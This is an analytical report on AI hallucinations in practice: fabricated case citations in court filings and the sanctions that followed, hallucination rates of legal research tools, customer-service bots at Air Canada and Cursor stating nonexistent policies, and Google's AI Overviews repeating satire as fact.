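Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", just as lawyers take help from junior colleagues and databases. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the result. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Fake opinions do not count as existing law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer can also break the rule by continuing to rely on an argument after learning that it has no basis.

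Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to meet the demanding standard of subjective bad faith, which depends on what each lawyer knew or intended. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and he could have penalised conduct that was merely unreasonable. A lawyer's "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it, can satisfy the bad faith test.

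Castel found that Schwartz had met this test by the time of the April affidavit. Schwartz had looked for Varghese and failed to find it, had read Avianca's brief, and understood that the court could not find the cases either. He told the court none of this. He also claimed that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research, then conceded at the hearing that ChatGPT was his research. Castel did not find that Schwartz had knowingly forged anything, the worse possibility that Willison had raised.

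Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith when he signed the March filing without any inquiry, especially as he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about and lied about being on vacation.

Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth after Avianca's brief or his April orders. The law firm Steptoe went a little too far in summarising the order as saying that he would not have sanctioned them if they had immediately admitted the truth. Castel's finding against LoDuca over the March filing suggests that an early confession might not have excused everything.

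On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions, enclosing the order, the hearing transcript and the April affidavit. He did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". The lawyers still apologised to Mata and seven judges, according to Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

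The penalty was small because Rule 11 limits sanctions to what will deter repetition. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, the lawyers had clean records, and the firm had arranged training. Castel also took account of the publicity. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, hoped the publicity would deter others (Weiser and Schweber, 2023, *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*), but lawyers went on filing invented citations in the following years.

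Mata's lawyers were probably not the first to file invented cases. In the week of the admission, Willison quoted a lawyer who said that opponents of two colleagues had just filed briefs written with ChatGPT that cited fake cases. One of the judges, in a small claims court, reportedly did not care. Like Bard's error, the one in Mata became famous after somebody checked and publicised it.

### Model, interface and lawyers

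ChatGPT invented the cases, so much of the responsibility for the false content lies with the model. Schwartz wanted real decisions, and he would have looked elsewhere if ChatGPT had replied that it could find none. Willison's experiment in May showed that ChatGPT could sometimes give that reply. At the hearing, Schwartz's lawyer argued that the cases had seemed real and that ChatGPT had "doubled down" when his client returned to it. Schwartz had asked for only one side of the argument, and ChatGPT had no case database to consult. These facts explain the invention more than they excuse it, because a lawyer may reasonably ask for supporting cases and nothing in the replies showed that ChatGPT was not looking them up.

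The interface also made the mistake easier. Users typed questions into a box, much as they would with a search engine, and ChatGPT answered in the first person. Weiser and Schweber found in Schwartz's log that it began replies with words such as "certainly!" and ended one with "I hope that helps!" Schwartz's lawyer told Castel that there had been no disclaimers and that the public needed a stronger warning. The first claim is doubtful, because by late May, at least, every page carried a notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The argument for a stronger warning is better, because a person who expects an occasional wrong date may not expect a complete court opinion with named judges to be fictional. Willison thought that users ignore such notices anyway. OpenAI was not a party to the case, and Castel's order required nothing of it.

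The lawyers could say with some justification that, when they made the March filing, the technology was new and the citations looked genuine. LoDuca could add that he had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. But this does not explain why neither man looked harder. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation, and Lee reports that he admitted he could have used LexisNexis at a bar association. Checking the cases was also the lawyers' professional duty, and they could not leave it to ChatGPT or a notice at the bottom of a page. After 15 March they had an opponent's written warning that the cases could not be found, yet they took ten weeks to admit where the cases had come from.

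## Invented citations in court after 2023

In May 2023 the blogger Willison hoped that the publicity around Mata v. Avianca would teach other lawyers to check what ChatGPT gave them. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, had found about 120 court decisions dealing with material that AI had made up, and by November 2026 he had found 2,334.

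### Charlotin's count

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a problem for courts and could find little data, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The table shows the database's growth, using figures from Robert, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the legal software company Vaquill, and the database itself, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

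| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

About 90% of the 712 decisions listed in December 2025 were issued that year. A few predate the order in Mata. In April 2023, for example, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

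Growth has recently slowed. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from those months. The quarterly figures imply that 944 decisions date from before 2026, but the database listed only 712 at the end of December, so he must have added more than 200 later. The number of cases added each day is less affected by this delay, and it fell too. However, it depends on how much time Charlotin spends on the database, and he told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting "to feel a bit too much". A real decline in late 2026 seems likely, but the evidence covers only a few months.

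Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An entry may record a fine, a warning or no penalty.

This rule excludes many incidents. An incident counts only if somebody notices the false citation, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. If a lawyer withdraws a bad brief before the judge rules, the incident may never be counted. Charlotin's coverage is also strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026 by including suspected ones.

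Charlotin himself doesn't find the total alarming. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the American cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill counted the database's entries in October 2026 and found 885 such cases in the United States, compared with 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

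A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* had reported 160 American cases involving self-represented parties and 114 involving lawyers, so both groups grew about fivefold in a year. The self-represented share stayed close to 60%, though it should have grown if the rise had come mainly from members of the public discovering chatbots.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, read the court orders in the 114 cases involving lawyers and looked up the 129 firms and government offices involved. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

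These figures count only those who were caught and don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that solo and small practices dominate the American profession, so we would expect them to account for a large share of cases. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes. Small firms do have fewer people to check a brief, and Pfefferkorn points to the pressures of heavy caseloads and limited support.

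### Why the number rose

More people now use AI to write court documents. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms between terms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% the year before. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026.

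Growth in the number of users can't fully explain the rise in cases. Magesh and colleagues cite a survey from early 2024 in which 35% of 384 law firms already worked with an AI provider. That share could at most have tripled, yet lawyers' cases in the database rose fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. However, firms may have used AI for far more of their work than before.

Better detection probably accounts for part of the difference. Charlotin began looking only in April 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier decisions. Opposing lawyers also have a financial reason to check citations, because courts have begun to reimburse them for time spent exposing fakes. Software makes the checking easier. In one Kansas case, a citation checker that Charlotin had built found at least two hallucinations in a brief, according to an earlier version of his database, though the judge did not establish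 whether there were any. Nobody has measured what share of invented citations courts caught in 2023 or catch now, so the size of this effect is unknown.

There is less evidence that models got worse. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) measured what percentage of the citations generated by successive GPT models were hallucinated, and found no consistent decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites results for eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 produced hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These uneven results can't by themselves explain a fifteenfold rise, but they do mean that improvements in the models did little to offset the growth in use. They also count against the view that each release hallucinates less than the one before.

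Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall in 2026. This fits the test results, because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and many lawyers have since moved to newer systems. Use of AI was still growing in 2026, so a real fall in cases would mean that AI-assisted filings contained fewer false citations on average, that fewer of those citations were caught, or both. More careful users could also have contributed. The database can't show what caused the fall, because 466 of its 587 entries for American lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

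The last possibility is that people trust AI more than they did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that the polish of the answers encourages users to assume they are correct. In one recent case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings cited nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI tool believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally, but both beliefs were wrong. But Schwartz had shown the same misplaced trust in 2023, when he took ChatGPT for a search engine, and no study cited here shows that such trust has grown.

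People without lawyers may start with a mistaken idea of the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may base its answer on that mistake. They also have less training in checking the answer.

### Research tools sold as reliable

Products built for legal research also hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues tested three in the spring of 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. LexisNexis, one of the vendors, had promised "hallucination-free" citations, and an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

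The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions that happened to make the products fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned a particular place or time, such as disagreements between federal courts or cases that had been overturned. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

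An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as incomplete if the assistant declined to respond or gave no source for its main claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

The last product is less safe than Lexis+ AI, although the right-hand column alone makes them look equal. It gave a complete answer to fewer than four questions in ten, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so contained more statements that could be false.

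The products did best on the false-premise questions, so those questions did not inflate the error rates. Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI answered a question about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, with a real decision by someone else. That citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that its link worked.

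LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Newer independent figures for these products are hard to find. Vaquill, which sells a competing product, reports that Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. It also says it could find no independent retest commissioned by either company. Vaquill has reasons to stress this, but the best-known error rates for legal research tools still describe products from early 2024.

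Court decisions show that the newer tools still make mistakes, but not how often. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Three months earlier, a California judge refused to punish a lawyer who cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that came from Bloomberg Law, because the judge considered relying on such a source an honest mistake.

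### Large firms and Anthropic's own lawyers

K&L Gates is one of only two firms in Pfefferkorn's sample with more than 1,000 lawyers. In 2025 it and a smaller firm, Ellis George, represented the plaintiff in Lacey v. State Farm in California. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, which worked it into the final text. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Each firm could assume that the other had, so the extra staff did not help. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a former judge handling disputes in the case, ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

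The error in Concord v. Anthropic was much smaller, but it was embarrassing because Anthropic's own assistant, Claude, made it. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and in April 2025 an Anthropic data scientist cited an academic article in a sworn statement. The publishers' lawyers could not find an article with that title and those authors. Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, another very large firm, explained that the article was real. They had given Claude a link to it and asked it to format the citation. Claude got the journal, year and link right but the title and authors wrong, and a manual check missed the mistake. The judge struck part of the statement.

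Unlike ChatGPT in Mata, Claude had only a clerical task, and the linked page contained the correct details. The citation was false, but the link led to a genuine article that supported the argument. Pfefferkorn left the case out of the sample because the database lists it under expert witnesses, not lawyers.

### The English High Court's warning

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, a barrister challenging the London borough of Haringey had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were invented, and the solicitor had taken them from the client's research. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, warned that lawyers who cite fake authorities in court risked contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation. She wrote that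 guidance alone was not enough and called on the profession's leaders to act.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Some of the 25 did not involve false law. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a victim statement that would make a judge weep.

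A senior Crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary precedent, according to another Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. The precedent apparently came from an AI answer during an internet search, an explanation two High Court judges called "unsatisfactory". If the report is right, the prosecutor may not have set out to use an AI assistant.

### Fletcher v. Experian

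In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief filed by Heather Hersh, who was defending a colleague against sanctions for poor preparation (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The brief attributed a sentence to the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox v. Vice* that does not appear in it. It also claimed that an earlier ruling had reversed a lawyer's sanctions, when that ruling had upheld them.

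Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges went through the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. Two other sources she named, Casetext and vLex, were AI products. She then admitted using AI but claimed she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court did not believe that claim. It fined her $2,500 and said that it would probably have imposed less if she had been frank.

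In 2024 the court considered a special rule requiring everyone to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided that the existing duties were sufficient and said so again in Fletcher, though it complained that the problem was getting worse.

### From invented cases to false quotations

Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often appear as "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Such a change is to be expected, because a tool that searches a legal database is more likely to return a real case but can still misstate what the case decided, as the products tested by Magesh and colleagues did. Lawyers are also more likely to catch a nonexistent case before they file it.

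Charlotin's records give only limited support. Of the 50 decisions listed between 9 and 23 January 2026, 47 involved something invented outright, nearly always a case. The other three involved only false quotations or misstatements. Such errors also appeared in 21 of the 47 decisions with inventions, as they had in Mata.

The January list is a small sample and predates most of the decline that Charlotin reports. It may also undercount subtler errors, because courts are less likely to notice them. Invented cases were clearly still common in early 2026. It is less clear whether false quotations have become more frequent or judges have started looking for them.

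Correcting a fabricated quotation can leave a false description of the case in its place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained in January 2026 that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon judge had already rejected a similar correction and called it a cover-up, after lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support.

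### How penalties changed

The largest penalties have grown since Castel imposed $5,000 in Mata. In April 2025 a New York judge described the usual range as $1,500 to $5,000. By December a court had ordered an Illinois firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500, and the lawyers' penalties in Couvrette eventually came to $110,204. Much of the increase is compensation for opponents' costs, which Avianca had not requested.

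Ordinary penalties have hardly changed. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000, less than the lawyers in Mata paid, among the 158 entries for American lawyers that gave a dollar figure in October 2026. Most entries gave no figure. In the 50 decisions from January 2026, some of which involved people without lawyers, courts issued a warning in 21 and imposed a fine or an order to pay costs in five.

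Courts can also restrict a lawyer's right to practise, which may hurt more than a fine. Colorado suspended a lawyer in November 2023 who had discovered before a hearing that his cases were fake, did not report it, and later blamed an intern. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, in Lnu v. Blanche, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. About a fifth of the American lawyers' entries now record a professional sanction.

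As in Mata, judges often punish lawyers more for how they respond to an error than for the error itself. The Ninth Circuit said that it might have been more lenient in Lnu if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their brief. Admitting the mistake does not always stop a lawyer from repeating it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the state's Supreme Court that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

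## Customer-service bots that invented company policy

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's bad advice, deciding that customers have no duty to check a chatbot's answers about the company's own rules. Lawyers, by contrast, have a professional duty to check the cases they cite. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a programming tool, sent customers replies citing a login rule that did not exist. Air Canada's chatbot was probably not a language model, although journalists often describe both cases as AI hallucinations.

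### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal included in its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

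The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to an Air Canada page titled "Bereavement travel". That page contradicted the reply, since it stated that the airline did not accept bereavement requests after a trip was over.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 Canadian each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply for it after travelling. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

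The two sides exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, after seeing the screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

### Why the tribunal held Air Canada responsible

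Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's interpretation of a broader argument, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on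 its website.

Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the other page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The chatbot's answer gave a deadline and named a form, so Moffatt had little reason to think that anything was missing, though a very careful customer might have followed the link. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

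Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, including taxes and fees. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two $10 errors in addition. The itemised fares actually give a difference of $670.88.)

### Whether the chatbot was a language model

Moffatt's chat took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the type of chatbot, and the law firm Lenczner Slaght pointed out that the airline gave no evidence of how the chatbot was created or trained. An Air Canada spokesperson later said that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine.

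The tribunal never examined that claim, but the date supports it. So does the reply, which looks like prepared text with its embedded link and standard instructions. The chatbot may have been rule-based, matching keywords in a question to answers written in advance. If so, the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script, as the law firm McMillan suggested in *A Word of Caution*.

If so, a person wrote the false sentence and the chatbot repeated it, so the case provides no evidence about how often language models invent policies. It does show that customers rely on what a company's chatbot tells them, and that a tribunal may find this reasonable.

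Many writers have nevertheless used it as an example of a language model's failings. Hackaday (2024) cited it when explaining why such models cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, listed it among recent chatbot hallucinations, along with a Virgin Money bot that scolded a customer for using the word "virgin", though that looks more like a crude word filter. Fisher also listed New York City's MyCity chatbot, which used generative AI and gave small business owners illegal advice. MyCity and Cursor are more relevant examples.

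### Cursor's one-device rule

Cursor is an AI programming assistant from the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 users complained that it kept logging them out when they switched between computers. In the company forum thread *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, users reported that a single login in version 0.48.9 created more than ten sessions, the records that keep a device logged in, while version 0.48.7 created one. The extra sessions appeared to push out the existing ones. One user was logged out by opening two Cursor windows on the same computer.

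A Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven asked Cursor's customer support about the logouts. "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot, which the company had not made clear to customers.

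BrokenToasterOven posted the answer on Reddit and announced that they were leaving. Others called the rule "asinine" and cancelled their subscriptions, including one who ran ten machines at once. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers left, and it is unclear how many received the false answer. *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, refers to several customers, while Fisher describes one email that many people read on Reddit.

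The company took about three hours to respond, according to Fisher. Michael Truell, its chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy", and said customers could use Cursor on multiple machines. He blamed "a front-line AI support bot", apologised, and said the company was investigating whether a change to improve session security had caused the logouts. eWeek reports that he later confirmed it had, and that Cursor fixed the fault, refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI.

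Cursor's policy was less clear than Truell's statement suggested. In the forum thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, one reply told customers not to use several devices at once. Later, someone apparently writing for the company confirmed that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time" and blamed the logouts on recent changes. A helper in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* wrote that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one device, but that this was unlikely for a paying customer with fewer than ten devices.

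Sam's rule may therefore have been a distorted version of a real restriction. The rule was a source error if the bot had retrieved text about using one machine at a time and turned it into one device per subscription, and a fabrication if it had no such text. Cursor has not explained how the bot produced the answer, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the developer of the underlying model as unknown. Either way, Sam invented the claim that the logouts were intentional, when a software fault had caused them.

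### What customers could check

Customers have no independent source for checking a company's policy. They normally ask the company, as Moffatt and Cursor's users did. By contrast, anyone could check Bard's claim about the telescope with a web search, and Avianca's lawyers could look for the missing cases in a legal database.

Moffatt at least had a link to the correct rule, while Cursor's users had conflicting forum replies. A false explanation is especially hard to doubt when it fits what customers can see, as Sam's did. Cursor was logging users out when they changed computers, as it would if it allowed only one device.

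Both companies knew the correct answer. Air Canada had published its rule, and Truell corrected Sam in a few sentences. If Air Canada's chatbot followed a script, its error was easier to prevent than Sam's. An employee can read a script before customers see it, and one correction fixes the answer for everyone. A language model writes new text each time and may answer the same question differently on different days. Marcus Merrell of the software-testing company Sauce Labs, quoted in eWeek, considered this variation a second problem besides the hallucination. Cursor could have tested Sam with sample questions, but it could not have read every answer in advance.

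### Liability for answers that a model writes

Rivers's reasoning seems to apply to a bot like Sam, because it depends on where the false statement appeared, not on how the software produced it. Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, expects courts to hold businesses responsible to consumers for the AI tools they use, at least initially. But Rivers's decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

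Liability is unsettled when another company built the model. Meghan Bridges, a lawyer, suggested to National Magazine that a business in Air Canada's position could bring the developer into the lawsuit and argue that the developer's product was defective. The customer might then want to sue the developer too, but would have to show that it owed a duty of care to someone who had bought nothing from it. The developer could reply that the business had trained the bot badly. Canadian courts had not decided these questions when the magazine's article appeared. Claims over search summaries and defamation raise further issues because in those cases the company is not describing its own policies.

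Sookman also doubts whether a customer who knows that a bot uses AI, and that AI makes mistakes, can reasonably rely on its answer. Reasonable reliance is part of what Moffatt had to prove. Cursor's new labels could therefore warn customers but also make it harder for them to recover their losses. Critics still had good reason to demand the labels. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote in a LinkedIn post that Goldman quotes that users hate being tricked by a machine that poses as a human.

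A label does not make a bot's answers more accurate or give customers a way to check them. A company could go further and disclaim all responsibility for its bot, but a lawyer at Gowling WLG observed that a sufficiently prominent disclaimer would make the bot "of questionable use to consumers". The argument that customers should not rely on a bot also seems weak when the company makes it their first point of contact, because doing so invites them to rely on it.

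### Restricting a bot to approved text

A company can reduce the risk by limiting its bot to text that employees have approved. In the strictest design, the bot finds the passage that best matches the question and displays it word for word. If no passage matches, the bot transfers the customer to a person. A looser design retrieves approved passages and lets a language model write the answer from them. Hackaday recommended retrieval over a language model alone for questions of fact.

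The strict design would probably have prevented Sam's false answer, because no approved passage would have contained the one-device rule. But it could not have given the right answer either, because the session fault was new and nobody had yet written an explanation for the bot to display. At best, it could have sent BrokenToasterOven to an employee.

By itself, restricting the chatbot to approved text might not have helped Air Canada. If the chatbot was following a script, its false answer was already approved. The airline needed the chatbot and the "Bereavement travel" page to use the same copy of the policy, so that employees could not update one and forget the other.

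These restrictions make a bot less useful. People often contact support because their problem is unusual or the published instructions did not work, and approved text is least likely to cover those cases. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, draws on guides written by its owner's legal editors. It did not fully answer most questions and still hallucinated on some of the rest, because a model that writes its own answers can misread an approved source as easily as any other.

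Passing customers to a person also works only if the system recognises that it lacks an answer. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Substack, a publishing platform, uses a language model as its first point of contact for support and promises a "seamless handoff" to human staff when the chatbot cannot help. If the model decides when to hand over, the arrangement depends on it declining to answer when it doesn't know, which language models often fail to do. Sam, for example, gave a false explanation for the logouts when it had no correct one.

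Cursor has since described how its support engineers use AI to search the program's code, its activity logs and earlier customer complaints to find where a reported error occurred. Such a search could have revealed the session fault, which would not have appeared on any policy page. But it takes an engineer's time, and companies adopt support bots largely to save that time.

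## Google's AI Overviews, from glue on pizza to the Munich judgment

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links on its search page, draw on the open web. Google released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon found them recommending glue as a pizza ingredient and rocks as a source of minerals. In May 2026, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishers. Some of those claims did not appear on any of the pages the overviews linked to.

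### How Google makes an overview

When a user enters a search, Google's software determines whether to show an AI Overview, and its ranking systems select pages that seem relevant. A customised language model then writes a short answer, which appears above the usual results with links to some of the pages. In the German version, according to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), users can click an icon beside a passage to open a box of related search results.

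In a post on 30 May 2024, Google wrote that AI Overviews show only information "backed up by top web results". The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested work similarly, but they search collections of legal material, while Google searches everything from medical journals to forum jokes. Overviews also reach people who used a search engine without choosing to consult an AI assistant.

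### The glue and the rocks

To stop cheese from sliding off a pizza, the overview advised users to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", according to Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*. 9to5Google traces the advice to a Reddit comment that was about ten years old and clearly a joke.

A reporter received another overview stating that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because of their minerals. The claim apparently came from an article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. Google explained that a geological software company had republished the article on its website, and that the overview linked to that copy. Appearing on a geology company's website may have made the article seem more credible.

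Both answers were source errors, because people had written the glue comment and the article about rocks, whereas the cases in Mata were invented. *HalluLens* defines hallucination to exclude accurate repetition of a page's errors, so the rocks answer might not be one under that definition. The change in 2024 was that Google was giving a model pages from the open web and publishing its summaries to millions of people. Anyone who counted these answers as fabrications could wrongly conclude that models had begun inventing more that year.

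Fabricating a fact and repeating a joke also need different remedies. A model that abstains when it lacks a fact will fabricate less, but it may still repeat a joke, because it appears to have both an answer and a source. Since most writing about pizza doesn't recommend glue, the model might have done better without retrieval.

### Google's explanation

Google argued that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other products based on language models might. It blamed the errors on misreading queries or nuances of language, and on a shortage of good pages, which it calls a "data void". Its example of a shortage was the rocks answer. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed the question.

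This is a convincing account of where the rocks answer came from, but Google did not have to give a false answer because of a data void. It could have shown the links without a summary, and several of its remedies did that. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had proved unhelpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. It also limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could offer misleading advice. Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements. Many of them block the overview before the language model has written anything, so they don't show that the model became better at recognising a joke.

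Google also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". It said that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But failing to reproduce an answer does not prove that a screenshot is fake, because Google was changing its results at the time and its system can give different answers to the same query seconds apart. Google acknowledged that the glue and rocks answers were real.

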